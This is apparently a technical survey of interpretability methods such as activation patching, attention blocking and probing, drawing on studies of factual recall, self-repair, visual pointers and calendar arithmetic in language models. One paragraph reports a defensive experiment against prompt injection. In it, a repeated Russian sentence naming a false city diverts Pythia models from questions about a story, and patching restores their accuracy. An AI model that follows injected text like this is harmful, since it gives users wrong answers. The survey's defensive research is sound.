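In *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg asked which layers have to process a name before a model can answer a question about it. They studied Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B, using 2,000 CounterFact prompts for each. Their main example is "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is", with the answer "German".

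They first find the layer at which processing of the name can stop. They take the state at the name's tokens after some layer and write it into every later layer at the same tokens, so later layers can read this state but cannot develop it further. If the model still answers "German", the name needed no further processing. They call this operation a lock, and they look for the earliest layer at which it preserves the answer. Like the freezing experiment, a lock separates reading a state from processing it, but it adds no corrupted information.

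They then look for layers the model can do without, using a second prompt in which Bill Gates replaces Angela Merkel and the answer is "English". To test a path through layers 4 and 8, for example, they do the following.

1. Give layer 4 the original embedding of "Angela Merkel", as if the earlier layers did not exist.
2. Pass layer 4's output for the name directly to layer 8.
3. Fill the skipped layers with the states for "Bill Gates", so that anything later tokens read from them points to the wrong answer.

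The path passes if the model still answers "German". The search starts from the embedding and takes the longest passing jump at each step, until it reaches a state that the model can lock without losing the answer. A second search removes the limit set by the first lock and looks for paths that end deeper in the model.

| | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Layers in the model | 32 | 36 |
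| Average earliest layer for a successful lock | 4.61 | 7.97 |
| Average path length, counting the embedding | 5.91 | 7.97 |
| Paths that skip at least one layer | 33.1% | 78.6% |
| Cases with a different, alternative path | 80.1% | 82.7% |
| Average length of the alternative path | 9.47 | 10.47 |
| Average last layer of the alternative path | 13.93 | 18.06 |

Most facts needed several layers, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that one MLP looks up the answer. The gaps are less general than the paper's title suggests. In Llama, two thirds of the paths had no gaps, and paths skipped only 0.7 layers on average, compared with 2.0 in Qwen. The alternative paths had much larger gaps, averaging 6.5 layers in Llama and 10.4 in Qwen.

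Hochman and colleagues also combined the start of one path with the end of another. At least one such hybrid worked for about a third of the prompts in each model. Different sequences of layers can evidently perform equivalent functions, and sometimes several layers in one path replace a single layer in another.

The researchers also tested whether the final state of a path was enough on its own. They placed it in all later layers and used the Bill Gates states in all earlier ones. The model still gave the right answer in 55.5% of cases for Llama and 44% for Qwen. In the other cases, the final state was not enough because later tokens also needed to read the name's state at earlier layers. A heatmap made by patching one layer at a time would understate how much those facts depend on the name.

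Hochman and colleagues suggest an explanation for the mismatch between tracing and editing, though they did not edit any weights to test it. If a name has to pass through several transformations, an edit can work by changing any necessary one, wherever the knowledge is stored. This explanation fits the results of Hase and colleagues.

These numbers also depend on the method. Taking the longest jump each time can miss other paths, and a layer that the model can skip may still contribute in an ordinary run. Filling the gaps with the name's own earlier state instead of the Bill Gates states barely changed path lengths, but the alternative paths in Llama ended around layer 18 instead of layer 14. The experiments do not establish whether a model ever uses the alternative paths when nobody interferes with it.

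### Backup behaviour

The same uncertainty applies to individual components, such as the backup name mover heads in GPT-2 small, which take over when the name mover heads are knocked out. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz et al., 2023) found similar behaviour during factual recall in a 7-billion-parameter model from Google DeepMind's Chinchilla family.

"The Hydra Effect" measured each layer's importance at the final token by its direct contribution to the logit of the model's top answer, and also by how far that logit fell when the layer's output was replaced with its output for other prompts. For most prompts and layers, the logit fell by less than the direct contribution. It should have fallen by at least as much, since the replacement also disrupts any later component that relies on the layer.

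Later layers compensated by changing what they added. When McGrath and colleagues replaced the output of attention layer 18 in one example, attention layer 20 contributed much more to the answer. Some late MLPs, which normally lower the top answer's logit, also lowered it less. On average, the compensation was incomplete. Dropout cannot explain it, because the model was trained without dropout.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found self-repair in several model families and sizes, using ordinary training text instead of a narrow task. The effect varied greatly between prompts and sometimes overcorrected. They traced part of it to the final normalisation step, which rescales the whole stream when one contribution disappears, and part to small groups of neurons that normally cancel some of a head's output.

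In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue that compensating components are active all along, although the word "backup" suggests that they wait for a failure. Suppose a later head adds nothing to the logit difference while an earlier head is intact, and adds 2 when the earlier head's output is removed. If only half of that output is removed, a head that switches on only after a failure would add either 0 or 2, while a head that responds in proportion would add 1.

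They ran this kind of test on true-or-false judgements in four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. In each, one or two neurons carried slightly more than half of the judgement. They shifted those neurons by degrees from their clean value ($\lambda = 1$) to their value for the opposite statement ($\lambda = -1$), and measured the contribution $E_r$ of each later component $r$. The results fitted a straight line,

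$$E_r(\lambda) = \text{own}_r + \gamma_r\lambda$$

where $\text{own}_r$ is the part that does not depend on the shifted neurons and $\gamma_r$ is how strongly the component responds to them. Of 81 later components, 68 had a slope clearly different from zero. In 52 of those, the slope was negative, so their contribution to the right judgement rose as the main signal weakened. Lines fitted at three points also predicted the response at two points in between.

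This is good evidence against a sudden switch in those components. But Ahmad and colleagues chose them because their weights promote or suppress words for truth and falsehood, so the proportions may not hold for other components. On the name task in GPT-2 small, seven of the ten heads they could test fit the same rule.

### What backups do to a heatmap

A toy model shows how a backup head can affect a residual stream heatmap. Head A copies the answer from the subject to the last token, which adds 4 to the logit difference. Head B, in a later layer, does nothing if A's output is present. If A's output is missing, B reads from the subject and adds 2. The logit difference is 4 in the clean run and 0 in the corrupted run.

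| Point of the patch | Subject, denoising | Last token, denoising | Subject, noising | Last token, noising |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before A | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Between A and B | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| After B | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Without the backup, both values of 0.5 would be 0. In the denoising heatmap, the subject position stays partly bright after A has read it, because B can still use the restored state. An experimenter might conclude that the model normally reads the subject in both layers. In the noising heatmap, corrupting the last token between A and B does only half the expected damage, which makes A look less important than it is. B appears to matter in both heatmaps, though it contributes nothing to the undisturbed run.

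Heimersheim and Nanda point out that backup components usually restore only part of what is lost, so noising an important component still tends to have a visible effect, but one that understates the component's importance.

Backup mechanisms can distort a heatmap of MLP outputs in a different way. Noising one MLP's output at the subject token leaves the name's embedding in the residual stream, and the alternative paths in Llama and Qwen suggest that deeper layers could sometimes recover the fact from it. Noising the whole residual stream at that token also removes the embedding, so later layers can recover the fact only from information at other token positions, including any already copied from the subject.

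## Experiments in which the answer shows what was carried

In most of the experiments so far, the two prompts differed in one detail, so a successful patch could only move the answer towards the source run's. The result looks the same whether the patched vector held the changed word, information about where to look, or the finished answer. Some researchers avoid this ambiguity by choosing prompts where each possibility would lead to a different answer.

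### A separate answer for each kind of content

Suppose the source prompt tells a story about Anna, who lives in Lima, and asks for the city. The target prompt tells a story about Bob, who lives in Paris, and asks for his name. The experimenter copies the residual stream at the last token from the source run into the target run and checks which answer the model gives.

| What the patch carried | Answer |
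|---|---|
| Nothing that the model uses | Bob |
| The question | Paris |
| The story | Anna |
| The finished answer, or the question and the story together | Lima |

"Paris" is not the right answer to either prompt, so if the model gives it consistently, the patch must have moved the question without the story. The experimenter counts how often each answer appears at each cell, so one sweep produces a separate heatmap for each row of the table. Neither prompt is corrupted, and the model should answer both correctly without patching.

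If both prompts end with the same token, the transformer's structure still fixes the two ends of the last column at "Bob" and "Lima", but not whether "Paris" or "Anna" appears in between.

### Moving a question to another story

Variengien and Winsor (2025), in *Look Before You Leap*, applied this design to 18 models with 125 million to 70 billion parameters. Their 15 tasks include answering questions about stories, translating, recalling facts and choosing the right variable in code. Each prompt combines a context, such as a story, with a request, such as a question about it.

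Every request in a task had to make sense with every context, and different requests about the same context had to have different one-token answers. The first rule excluded CounterFact, the dataset that Meng and colleagues used, because many of its questions fit only some subjects. For example, a question about a subject's capital city doesn't make sense if the subject is a person.

For each model and task, the experiments patched the last token one layer at a time, using 100 randomly chosen pairs of prompts. These are the results for story questions in Pythia-2.8b, which has 32 layers.

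| Layer of the patch | Result |
|---|---|
| Before layer 13 | The target's own answer, as probable as without a patch |
| Layers 15 and 16 | The source's question applied to the target's story, as accurately as in a normal run |
| After layer 27 | The source's answer, with over 80% of the usual probability for a right answer |

A damaged model might name Paris just because Paris is in the story. To allow for this, the accuracy scale sets 0 at the accuracy the model would get by answering a random question about the story, and 1 at its normal accuracy. On this scale, the score for the source's question jumped from 0 to 1 between layers 14 and 15.

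The jump probably marks where the question reaches the last token, not where the model processes its meaning. Variengien and Winsor suspect that much of this processing happens earlier, at the question's own tokens. Their sweep covered only the last token, so it could not test this.

The same pattern appeared in 98 of the 106 combinations of model and task in which the model was right more than 70% of the time. In those 98, a patch at the best layer gave the answer to the source's request about the target's context at least 70% of the usual probability for a right answer. Choosing the best layer afterwards slightly inflates this count. For story questions, though, the patch worked across a range of middle layers in every model tested.

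Patching also worked between prompts where the question came before the story and prompts where it came after. The vector must therefore represent the question in a way that does not depend on its position in the prompt.

In the factual recall tasks, the patch transferred the relation, such as the continent where someone lived, but the answer was still about the target prompt's subject. We would expect this if attention in later layers reads the requested property from the subject's tokens, as Meng and colleagues proposed.

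The main exception was an induction task in large models. The prompt lists random pairs such as "etmNX:TzgIS" and then repeats "etmNX:", and the model has to supply the string that followed it the first time. Variengien and Winsor suggest that the task is so simple that large models carry out both steps several times in overlapping layers. No layer would then hold the request before retrieval has begun. They did not test this explanation.

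### Does the patched model work normally?

A patch might produce "Paris" through a mechanism that the model never uses on ordinary text. To check for this, Variengien and Winsor wrote a third set of prompts whose text combined the target's story with the source's question. They used Pythia-2.8b and patched from questions about the character's name into questions about the season.

After the patch, the model gave the character's name an average probability of 0.69 and the season almost none. The attention heads' direct contributions to the answer were about 11% smaller than on the natural prompts, and the MLPs' contributions were about 5% larger. So the later layers responded to the patched question much as they would to a real one.

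A related test shows that the question controls more than where the heads attend. Variengien and Winsor left the residual stream unpatched and forced every head to attend to the story as it did on the natural prompts. The model then gave the character's name a probability of only 0.14. They speculate that late MLPs could still detect the original question and counteracted an answer that didn't fit it.

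The heads and MLPs that wrote the answer varied greatly from prompt to prompt. Variengien and Winsor listed the components responsible for more than 3% of the effect on each prompt. On average, the lists for two prompts overlapped by only 18%, whereas repeated measurements on the same prompt overlapped by 83%. Some heads helped only when the answer was one particular city, such as Cusco or Valencia. A cell can therefore be equally strong for every prompt even though different heads use its contents each time.

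Variengien and Winsor also used the patch against prompt injection, in which text inside a document diverts a model from its task. They added a Russian sentence naming a false city seven times to English stories, which reduced Pythia-12b's accuracy on questions about the city to 15.5%. Patching the last token from a single human-checked prompt raised accuracy to 97.5%. With a different distracting text, the same method raised the accuracy of the much smaller Pythia-410m from 0% to 70.5%. Every question in this test asked for the city, so one checked prompt could supply the right question each time, but a real assistant would need a suitable prompt for each new request.

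### Finding a letter in a picture

Gandikota and colleagues designed prompts with five possible outcomes for their November 2026 study of Qwen3-VL-8B, a 36-layer model that takes images and text as input. Each image is a strip of four panels, each containing a shape with a letter inside it. The text is a question such as "What is the letter inside the star?" followed by "Answer:". The model has to find the correct panel and then read its letter.

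Here is an invented pair that follows their rules.

| Run | Panel 1 | Panel 2 | Panel 3 | Panel 4 | Shape in the question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source | square, A | circle, B | star, C | heart, E | star |
| Target | star, F | heart, G | circle, H | square, M | heart |

Without a patch, the source run answers C and the target run answers G. After a patch, the target's answer depends on what the patch carried.

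| Content carried | Answer | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing that the model uses | G | The target's heart contains G |
| The finished answer | C | The source's star contains C |
| A pointer to the chosen panel | H | The source run chose panel 3, which contains H in the target |
| The request for a star | F | The target's star contains F |
| The layout of the source image | M | The source's heart is in panel 4, which contains M in the target |

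The image comes before the question, and the patches covered only the text after the image. Later layers could therefore always read the letters in the target's image, so a patch that carries a pointer leads to a different letter than one that carries a finished answer.

Gandikota and colleagues patched the whole residual stream at every text token and layer, on 500 pairs that they had not used to design the experiment. Patching had an effect only at the token naming the shape and at the final colon.

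| Patched token | Layers | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| Shape | Up to 15 | The request moves |
| Shape | Around 20 | The pointer moves in 36.1% of cases |
| Colon | Up to 20 | The answer stays the same in at least 99.6% of cases |
| Colon | 23–29 | The pointer moves, in 78.6% of cases at layer 24 |
| Colon | From 30 | The source's letter appears in at least 95% of cases |

If the researchers had scored only the source's letter, the heatmap would have had a single bright band, at the colon from layer 30 onward, and they would have missed both the request and the pointer.

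### How the model produces and moves the pointer

To find the responsible components, Gandikota and colleagues first patched the output of individual attention heads at the shape token. They identified 16 heads in layers 15 to 21, which they call binding heads. Patching the outputs of all 16 together moved the pointer in 85.9% of cases, while patching 16 random heads from the same layers did so in at most 0.1%.

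An attention head's weights are computed by comparing the query at the current token with the key at each earlier token. The next experiment separately replaced the heads' queries, keys and values with their counterparts from the source run, and the effects differed.

| Replaced at the shape token | What moved | Share of cases |
|---|---|---|
| Queries of eight heads | The request | 81.0% |
| Image keys read by eight heads | The layout | 83.1% |
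| Queries and image keys of both groups | The pointer | 95.0% |
| Image values read by the binding heads | Nothing | 95.4% |

These results show that the heads compute a location from queries that specify which shape to look for and keys that indicate where each shape is. The heads do not retrieve the letter, since replacing the image values left the answer unchanged.

The queries depend on information about the requested shape, which appears to come from the first MLP. Patching that MLP's output at the shape token changed the request in 98.3% of cases, while patching any other MLP changed it in at most 6.1%. This supports Nanda's suggestion that patching the first MLP in GPT-2 small is much like replacing the word itself.

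Next, 16 relay heads, mostly in layers 19 to 23, bring the pointer to the colon. Patching the values they read from the text moved the pointer in 87.5% of cases. But those values could also have carried other useful information from the source's text. To rule this out, Gandikota and colleagues made a second copy of the target run in which they patched only the binding heads' outputs. They then had the relay heads in an otherwise unaltered target run read the shape token's values from that copy. The pointer still moved in 89.0% of cases.

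Blocking attention is a check that uses no information from a source run. When Gandikota and colleagues stopped the relay heads at the colon from attending to the text, the model kept its correct answer in only 7.8% of cases. Blocking the same number of randomly chosen heads left 99.8% of answers intact.

Another group of heads, the gaze heads, uses the pointer to read the letter. In 74.0% of cases, patching the queries of 32 of these heads at the colon made the model read the panel chosen in the source run.

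### Why the pointer seems weaker where the model computes it

The binding heads produce the pointer at the shape token, but patching the residual stream there moves the pointer in only 36% of cases, compared with 79% at the colon. The difference arises partly because the pointer reaches the colon by two routes, which Gandikota and colleagues blocked separately and together.

| Tokens that cannot attend to the shape token | Right answers kept |
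|---|---|
| The colon | 99.7% |
| The tokens between the shape and the colon | 90.6% |
| Both | 25.3% |

Either route alone is nearly sufficient. With both blocked, the model does about as well as guessing among four panels. A patch at the shape token around layer 20 therefore competes with copies of the target's own pointer already present at the tokens in between.

The results for the relay heads agree with this. Giving these heads the source's values at the shape token alone moved the pointer in 47.3% of cases, compared with 87.5% when they received the source's values for all the text after the image. The question mark alone moved it in 9.9% of cases, and no other single token did so in more than 0.2%.

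The positions of the heads suggest that the choice of layer matters too. Five of the 16 binding heads are in layers 20 and 21, so a patch just before layer 20 omits their contributions from the source run. These heads then run on a mixture of the source's request and the target's image, which can favour the wrong panel. A later patch would include those contributions, but by then more of the tokens that follow have read the target's pointer, so no single layer is ideal. Patching the binding heads' outputs avoids the problem because it supplies each part of the pointer at the layer where the model normally writes it.

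The routes meet at the colon, where the pointer is mostly complete by layer 24. The patch still fails there in about a fifth of cases, possibly because some of the tokens in between also read the letter itself from the image, which gives the colon another source for the target's answer. When Gandikota and colleagues blocked the gaze heads from attending to the image, the model still gave the right answer 88.2% of the time. When they also blocked those tokens from attending to it, this fell to 2.6%.

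The success rate also depends on the task. With coloured circles instead of different shapes, the same patch at the colon moved the pointer in 95.3% of cases. With three-letter words instead of single letters, it did so in 46.1% of cases when the prompt still asked for a letter. The 36% and 79% therefore measure how often the patched copy outweighs everything else that affects the answer, not how much of the pointer is present at a token.

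### A count, a set or a place

The same approach can distinguish between different ways of representing the same information. When Qwen3-VL-8B lists several letters from left to right, the comma after each letter holds the record of progress described earlier. Gandikota and colleagues also tested what form this record takes.

In the source run, the model had already listed the letters in panels 2 and 4. The target image had hearts in panels 1, 2, 3 and 6, and the model had not yet listed any. The experiment copied the residual stream at the last comma in the source run to the colon in the target run, then checked which heart the model listed first.

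| Possible record at the comma | Expected choice |
|---|---|
| Two answers written | The third heart, in panel 3 |
| Panels 2 and 4 done | The first heart outside those panels, in panel 1 |
| Done up to panel 4 | The next heart after panel 4, in panel 6 |

At layers 13 to 18, the model chose panel 3 in 78% to 91% of cases. At layers 20 and 21, it chose panel 6 in about 98% of cases and panel 1 in at most 1.2%. The low rate for panel 1 rules out a record of the set at those two layers, so the comma must carry a location in the image by then.

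The evidence for a count in the earlier layers is weaker. Panel 3 holds the third heart, but also the first heart after panel 2, so a state that meant "start after panel 2" would lead to the same choice.

A similar ambiguity appeared in even earlier layers, where the patch made the model skip one heart, as if it had already written one answer. In a related experiment, Gandikota and colleagues grouped the pairs by the location of the first matching shape. The model skipped that shape in 80.6% of cases when it was in panel 1, but in only 8.6% when it was in panel 2 and 4.7% when it was in panel 3. This looks more like a tendency to move past panel 1 than a count. Such prompts distinguish only between explanations the experimenters considered when writing them.

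### Weekdays and the limit of a whole-vector patch

*Arithmetic in the Wild* applies this kind of test to the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, using questions about weekdays, months and hours. Suppose the source question is "What day is two days after Monday?" and the target question is "What day is four days after Thursday?" The possible answers are as follows.

| Content carried | Calculation | Answer |
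|---|---|---|
| Nothing that the model uses | Thursday + 4 | Monday |
| The number | Thursday + 2 | Saturday |
| The starting day | Monday + 4 | Friday |
| The result, or both inputs | Monday + 2 | Wednesday |

Patching the last token at layer 15 transferred the number alone in 81% of cases, and from about layer 18 it transferred the result.

The paper's example of the number patch does not distinguish all of these outcomes. Patching the number from "two days after Monday" into "five days after Thursday" should give Saturday, which is Thursday plus two. But Monday plus five is also Saturday, so the same answer would appear if the patch had carried the starting day instead. About one in seven randomly chosen pairs should have this problem, too few to explain a success rate of 81%.

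No patch at the last token transferred the starting day alone, because the number of days to add arrives there before the starting day does. Suppose the last token's stream holds only two values, the number of days to add and the starting day, with Monday as 1. Before the starting day arrives, the source's vector is (2, 0) and the target's is (4, 0). Patching replaces the target's vector with (2, 0), attention then adds the target's starting day, Thursday, to make (2, 4), and the sum is 6, or Saturday.

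After the starting day arrives, the vectors are (2, 1) and (4, 4). The patch now replaces both numbers, so the answer is Wednesday. Getting Friday would require the mixed vector (4, 1), which no whole-vector patch can produce.

The answer "Wednesday" is also ambiguous, because it appears whether the patched vector contains 2 and 1 separately or the model has already added them to make 3. The sweep therefore cannot show whether the addition happens before or after the patched point. The answer "Lima" in the story example is ambiguous for the same reason.

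*When Models Decide and When They Bind* (2026) uses multiple-choice prompts that list the same options in different orders, and patches the residual stream at the line break after an answer option. The patch worked much better between options with the same content than between options with the same letter, which suggests that the full vector carries a lot of information about the content. The paper therefore also patches a single direction, chosen with a probe, and leaves the rest of the vector unchanged.

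### Patching only part of the vector

*Arithmetic in the Wild* separates the two inputs in a similar way, with a subspace of several directions. If the columns of a matrix $R$ are perpendicular directions of length 1, the patched state is

$$h_{\text{patched}} = h_{\text{target}} + RR^{T}\,(h_{\text{source}} - h_{\text{target}})$$

This replaces the part of the vector that lies along those directions and keeps the rest. If $R$ covered every direction, $RR^T$ would be the identity matrix and the formula would patch the whole vector. To find $R$, the paper uses distributed alignment search, which adjusts the directions until patching them produces the expected answers. The search trains on 3,584 pairs of prompts and is tested on another 512.

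Unlike the ordinary patch, the method could isolate the starting day. The table shows how often patches at the last token in layer 18 gave the expected answer.

| Task | Starting point, before the MLP | Number to add, before the MLP | Result, after the MLP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 98.7% | 98.5% | 98.3% |
| Months | 93.4% | 97.5% | 85.2% |
| Hours | 94.0% | 95.6% | 94.3% |

For weekdays and months, eight directions in the 4,096-dimensional vectors were enough. After the MLP in layer 18, the success rate for the starting month fell by about 80 percentage points. The inputs are thus separate before this MLP and mostly combined after it, which is good evidence that the MLP performs much of the addition.

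*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* showed that patching a subspace can mislead, because a direction chosen for its effect may work by activating a pathway that the model does not normally use. In this case, there is separate evidence from the model's neurons. Switching off just 28 neurons in the layer-18 MLP reduced accuracy on ordinary addition from 95% to 24%.

Patching between different tasks in the paper also tested what kind of result the model computes. For "Six months after August", the model could compute the ordinary sum of 14, the number 2 for the second month, or the word "February" directly. When the relevant subspace was patched from month questions into ordinary addition prompts, the model gave either the ordinary sum or a number exactly 100 higher, such as 114 instead of 14, in more than 60% of cases. It never named a month. Sums of 9 and 21 produced different answers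 even though both correspond to September. So the model first computes the ordinary sum and later converts it to a month.

The evidence for weekdays is less clear. Patching into addition prompts gave consistent results only if we assume the model counts Monday as 5, and that assumption was inferred from those same results. The paper does not establish why the model would number the days this way.

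## Checks by blocking attention and by probing

A patching heatmap suggests at which layers information moves from one token to another. Researchers can test this interpretation with probes and attention blocking, neither of which copies anything between runs. Attention blocking, also called attention knockout, stops one position from attending to another at chosen layers.

### What blocking should show

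An attention head scores every position it can attend to and converts the scores into weights $w_j$ that add up to 1. To block position $c$, experimenters usually set its score to minus infinity, which gives

$$w_c' = 0, \qquad w_j' = \frac{w_j}{1 - w_c} \quad (j \neq c)$$

The head then takes nothing from $c$ and more from the other positions. If the weights were 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, blocking the first position would raise the others to 0.6 and 0.4. He, Liu and colleagues (2026) avoid this in *Late Attention Layers Alone Can Copy Entity Tokens* by setting the weight to zero after the conversion, which would leave the others at 0.3 and 0.2.

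Suppose patching a name changes the answer up to layer 10 and has no effect after layer 14. The last important read of the name must then happen in layers 11 to 14. Blocking attention to the name in those layers should damage the answer, and blocking it only from layer 15 on should have no effect. Blocking it only in the first ten layers may also do little, because later layers can still read the name.

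*Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) shows the expected pattern for a trigger phrase in a 32-layer model. Blocking attention to the trigger in only the late layers had no effect. Extending the block to earlier layers gradually weakened the trigger's influence until the block reached layer 17. Layer 0 also mattered, perhaps because the block stopped the trigger's own tokens from attending to one another.

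### Blocking in factual recall

The best-known use of the method is *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (Geva, Bastings and colleagues, 2023), which studies how GPT-2 XL and GPT-J complete prompts such as "Beats Music is owned by". The study used about 1,200 prompts per model from CounterFact and blocked the last token's attention to different parts of each prompt, in nine adjacent layers at a time for GPT-2 XL and five for GPT-J.

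Blocking attention to the subject in the middle-to-upper layers lowered the probability of the answer by up to 60%. Blocking attention to the other words, which express the relation ("is owned by"), lowered it by 35% to 45% at earlier layers. The late effect for the subject fits the handover that patching showed at layers 25 to 35 for facts in GPT-2 XL.

Geva and colleagues noted that causal tracing tests where information is located, while blocking attention tests where it moves. To see what moved, they also applied the model's final readout to each attention layer's output at the last token. In GPT-2 XL, the top word matched the model's answer in at least one layer for 68.2% of prompts. At the subject, that word ranked about 1,000th on average, so attention selected it from many candidates.

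*Relation Before Entity* (Agarwal, 2026) later reproduced this order by patching the last token's state in four models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. In one test, the target prompt asked for the capital of France and the source prompt asked for the language of Japan. An answer of "French" means that the patch moved only the relation, while "Japanese" means that it moved the source's answer. At each model's best middle layer for this test, 79% to 86% of patches moved only the relation and at most 11% moved the answer.

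Agarwal also patched the subject, using pairs that differed only in the subject. In the early layers, patches at the subject changed the answer in 90% to 100% of cases, while patches at the last token did so in about 2%. In the late layers, patches at the last token changed the answer in 88% to 97% of cases, and patches at the subject did so in 2% to 4%. In Llama-3 8B, the last token became the more effective position around layers 20 to 22, whereas patching the relation at the last token had become effective around layer 10.

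The order is less clear in multilingual models. *Paths Not Taken* (2025) found that blocking either the subject or the relation had its main effect in layers 10 to 20, for both English and non-English prompts. In *How Do Multilingual Language Models Remember Facts?* (2024), blocking the words outside the subject mattered in both early and late layers, so this information did not all arrive first.

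### Option names in a decision model

The most detailed comparison of blocking and patching so far concerns Laya, a model with 421 million parameters that chooses between options without generating text. Its input contains a question, a list of options and a text to judge. Each option has a name and a description, preceded by a marker token where the model computes the option's score. *Deneb-Vritra* (Khan, P and Shaik, 2026) studies what happens when names and descriptions disagree.

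The experiment moves each option's name onto the next option's description. Suppose the text is a complaint about a double charge, and the options are "billing", "technical" and "other". After the move, "other" is paired with the description of payments and "billing" with the description of technical faults, so a model that follows descriptions should choose "other". Across 951 synthetic questions, a version of Laya that Khan and colleagues had fine-tuned chose the option with the right name in 58.8% of cases and the one with the right description in 33.1%.

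Laya's encoder has 28 layers, numbered from 0, and its tokens can attend both forwards and backwards, so a marker can take in information from the name after it. To find the layers where this happens, Khan and colleagues used the original names as the clean prompt and the moved names as the corrupted one. They restored all the name tokens or all the markers after one layer, and measured how much of its lead the option with the right description regained. These are the recoveries on 160 questions.

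| Restored after layer | 8 | 12 | 13 | 15 | 16 | 17 | 20 | 24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name tokens | 0.91 | 0.93 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.56 | 0.41 | 0.17 | 0.00 |
| Markers | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.33 | 0.41 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.97 | 1.00 |

The early values for the names stay below 1 at least partly because the experiment could patch only the 86% of names with matching token lengths. On another 160 questions with different sets of options, the main handover was again at layer 16, where patching the names recovered 0.66 and patching the markers recovered 0.70.

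### Why an early patch can wear off

Restoring the markers before layer 13 has almost no effect, but their clean states may already have contained the name. The names are still in the wrong places in the patched run, so in layers 13 to 16 the markers attend to them and pick up the wrong information again. A dark cell can therefore hold the right information and have no effect because later layers replace or outweigh it.

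Patching the source of the corruption at the same time prevents this. When Khan and colleagues restored markers, names and descriptions together, recovery was at least 0.86 at every layer. *(How) Do Language Models Track State?* (2025) uses prefix patching, which replaces every state up to a chosen position at one layer. After that, later tokens have no corrupted states to read from that part of the prompt.

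### Blocking finds the same layers

Khan and colleagues then left the inputs and states unchanged and blocked each marker from attending to its own option's name. The table gives the results for all 320 questions.

| Attention blocked from each marker | Chose the right name after the names moved | Correct with original names |
|---|---|---|
| None | 66.9% | 90.3% |
| To its name, layers 12–15 | 56.6% | 90.6% |
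| To its name, layers 14–17 | 16.2% | 90.0% |
| To its name, layers 16–19 | 15.0% | 90.0% |
| To its name, layers 18–21 | 51.6% | 90.3% |
| To its name, all layers | 3.8% | 90.6% |
| To its description, layers 14–17 | 86.2% | 88.4% |

Blocking groups of layers within the first eight lowered the rate by at most 0.6 points. This surprised Khan and colleagues, who had predicted in writing that the markers would read the names in those layers.

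Blocking one layer at a time matches the patching results even more closely. Blocking layer 16 had by far the largest effect, lowering the rate by 41.2 points, and layer 13 was one of only three others that lowered it by five points or more. The markers' recovery jumps at these same two layers in the patching table.

The two methods disturb the model in very different ways, so their agreement makes it unlikely that the handover is a side effect of either one. Blocking also shows that information about the name takes a direct route, without first passing through the description tokens. Stopping those tokens from attending to the names at every layer did not reduce the model's reliance on names.

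The agreement does not identify a particular head. Removing any single head changed the rate by at most 8.8 points, and the size of that change was almost uncorrelated with how much the head attended to the names (correlation 0.01 across all 448 heads).

### Two measurements that should differ

Patching the description tokens recovered almost nothing at any layer, but blocking attention to them raised the model's reliance on names from 66.9% to 86.2%. These results are consistent because the descriptions are the same in both prompts. Patching them therefore changes little, while blocking attention to them removes everything a marker would have received from them, including the information the prompts share.

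If blocking a token has an effect and patching it does not, the model probably uses information there that is the same in both prompts. Patching can have an effect when blocking does not if the information can reach the answer by another route, or if it moved to other tokens in a layer before the block.

This difference also helped explain why one version of Laya relied much less on names. Khan and colleagues had trained it on extra examples with misleading or meaningless names, and its output followed the moved name in only 11.2% of cases. Blocking attention to the descriptions in layers 14 to 17 raised the rate to 55.9%. The model still used the names, but the descriptions usually had more influence.

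All these results come from one architecture and four sets of options, and another language model wrote the questions. In longer inputs, some of Laya's layers could attend only to nearby tokens, so the same information might take a different route.

### What blocking can miss

Blocking attention in a few layers does not remove information that has already passed through earlier ones. Geva and colleagues call this leakage and blocked several layers at once to reduce it. Information can also travel through a third token. The pointer in Qwen3-VL-8B did this when researchers blocked only one of its two routes to the colon token.

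In a task where Qwen3-8B had to repeat a name from its prompt, He and colleagues found a less obvious problem. They blocked the other words in the prompt from attending to the name, but let the position that produces the answer attend to it. Almost half of the answers then referred to the right person or thing in different words, such as "George" for "Orwell".

In two of the five types of prompt, many answers were completely wrong. The answer position could still attend to the name, but in the late layers it attended to it much less than before. When He and colleagues restored its attention to the earlier level, nearly all the answers were right again, though not always word for word. The blocked connections had affected the answers by influencing where a later token attended, even if they did not carry the name itself.

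### When a probe succeeds and a patch fails

A probe can show that information is present at a token, and a patch can show whether the model uses it from there. In Laya, probes identified an option's name from its marker with at least 90% accuracy from layer 0 onward, but patching the markers had almost no effect until layer 13. The model's choice depended on information that reached the markers after the name was already there.

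The result also depends on what the probe is trained to detect. Khan and colleagues trained another probe to tell whether an option had the right name for the text, which requires more than recognising the name. At layer 16, the same layer as the handover, this signal became clearly stronger than the signal for the right description.

In its experiments on rhyming couplets, *Where's the Plan?* also used probes at each layer to predict the last word of the second line before the model had written any of it. In the largest Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 models tested, probes at the line break did much better than probes at the words that followed.

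Yet patching at the line break affected only one of these three models, Gemma-3-27B. This effect rose around layer 30, just as the effect of patching the first line's rhyming word dropped sharply.

The markers in Laya suggest that the patches may have failed in the other two because the line break reads the original rhyming word again after the patch. An experimenter can rule this out by patching the line break at every layer in the same run. The table shows how often the second line then rhymed with the source prompt's word.

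| Model | Line break patched at all layers | Rhyming word patched at all layers |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | 67% | 85% |
| Qwen3-32B | 1% | 76% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 2% | 75% |

Attention from the line break back to the rhyming word cannot explain the results for Qwen and Llama, because the patch overwrote the line break's state after every layer. The later words probably attend directly to the rhyming word. The line break might still contribute a little, since the original word remained in the prompt and could have masked the patch's effect. The experiments used only five pairs of prompts, but the gap between Gemma and the other models is far too large to be explained by the small sample.

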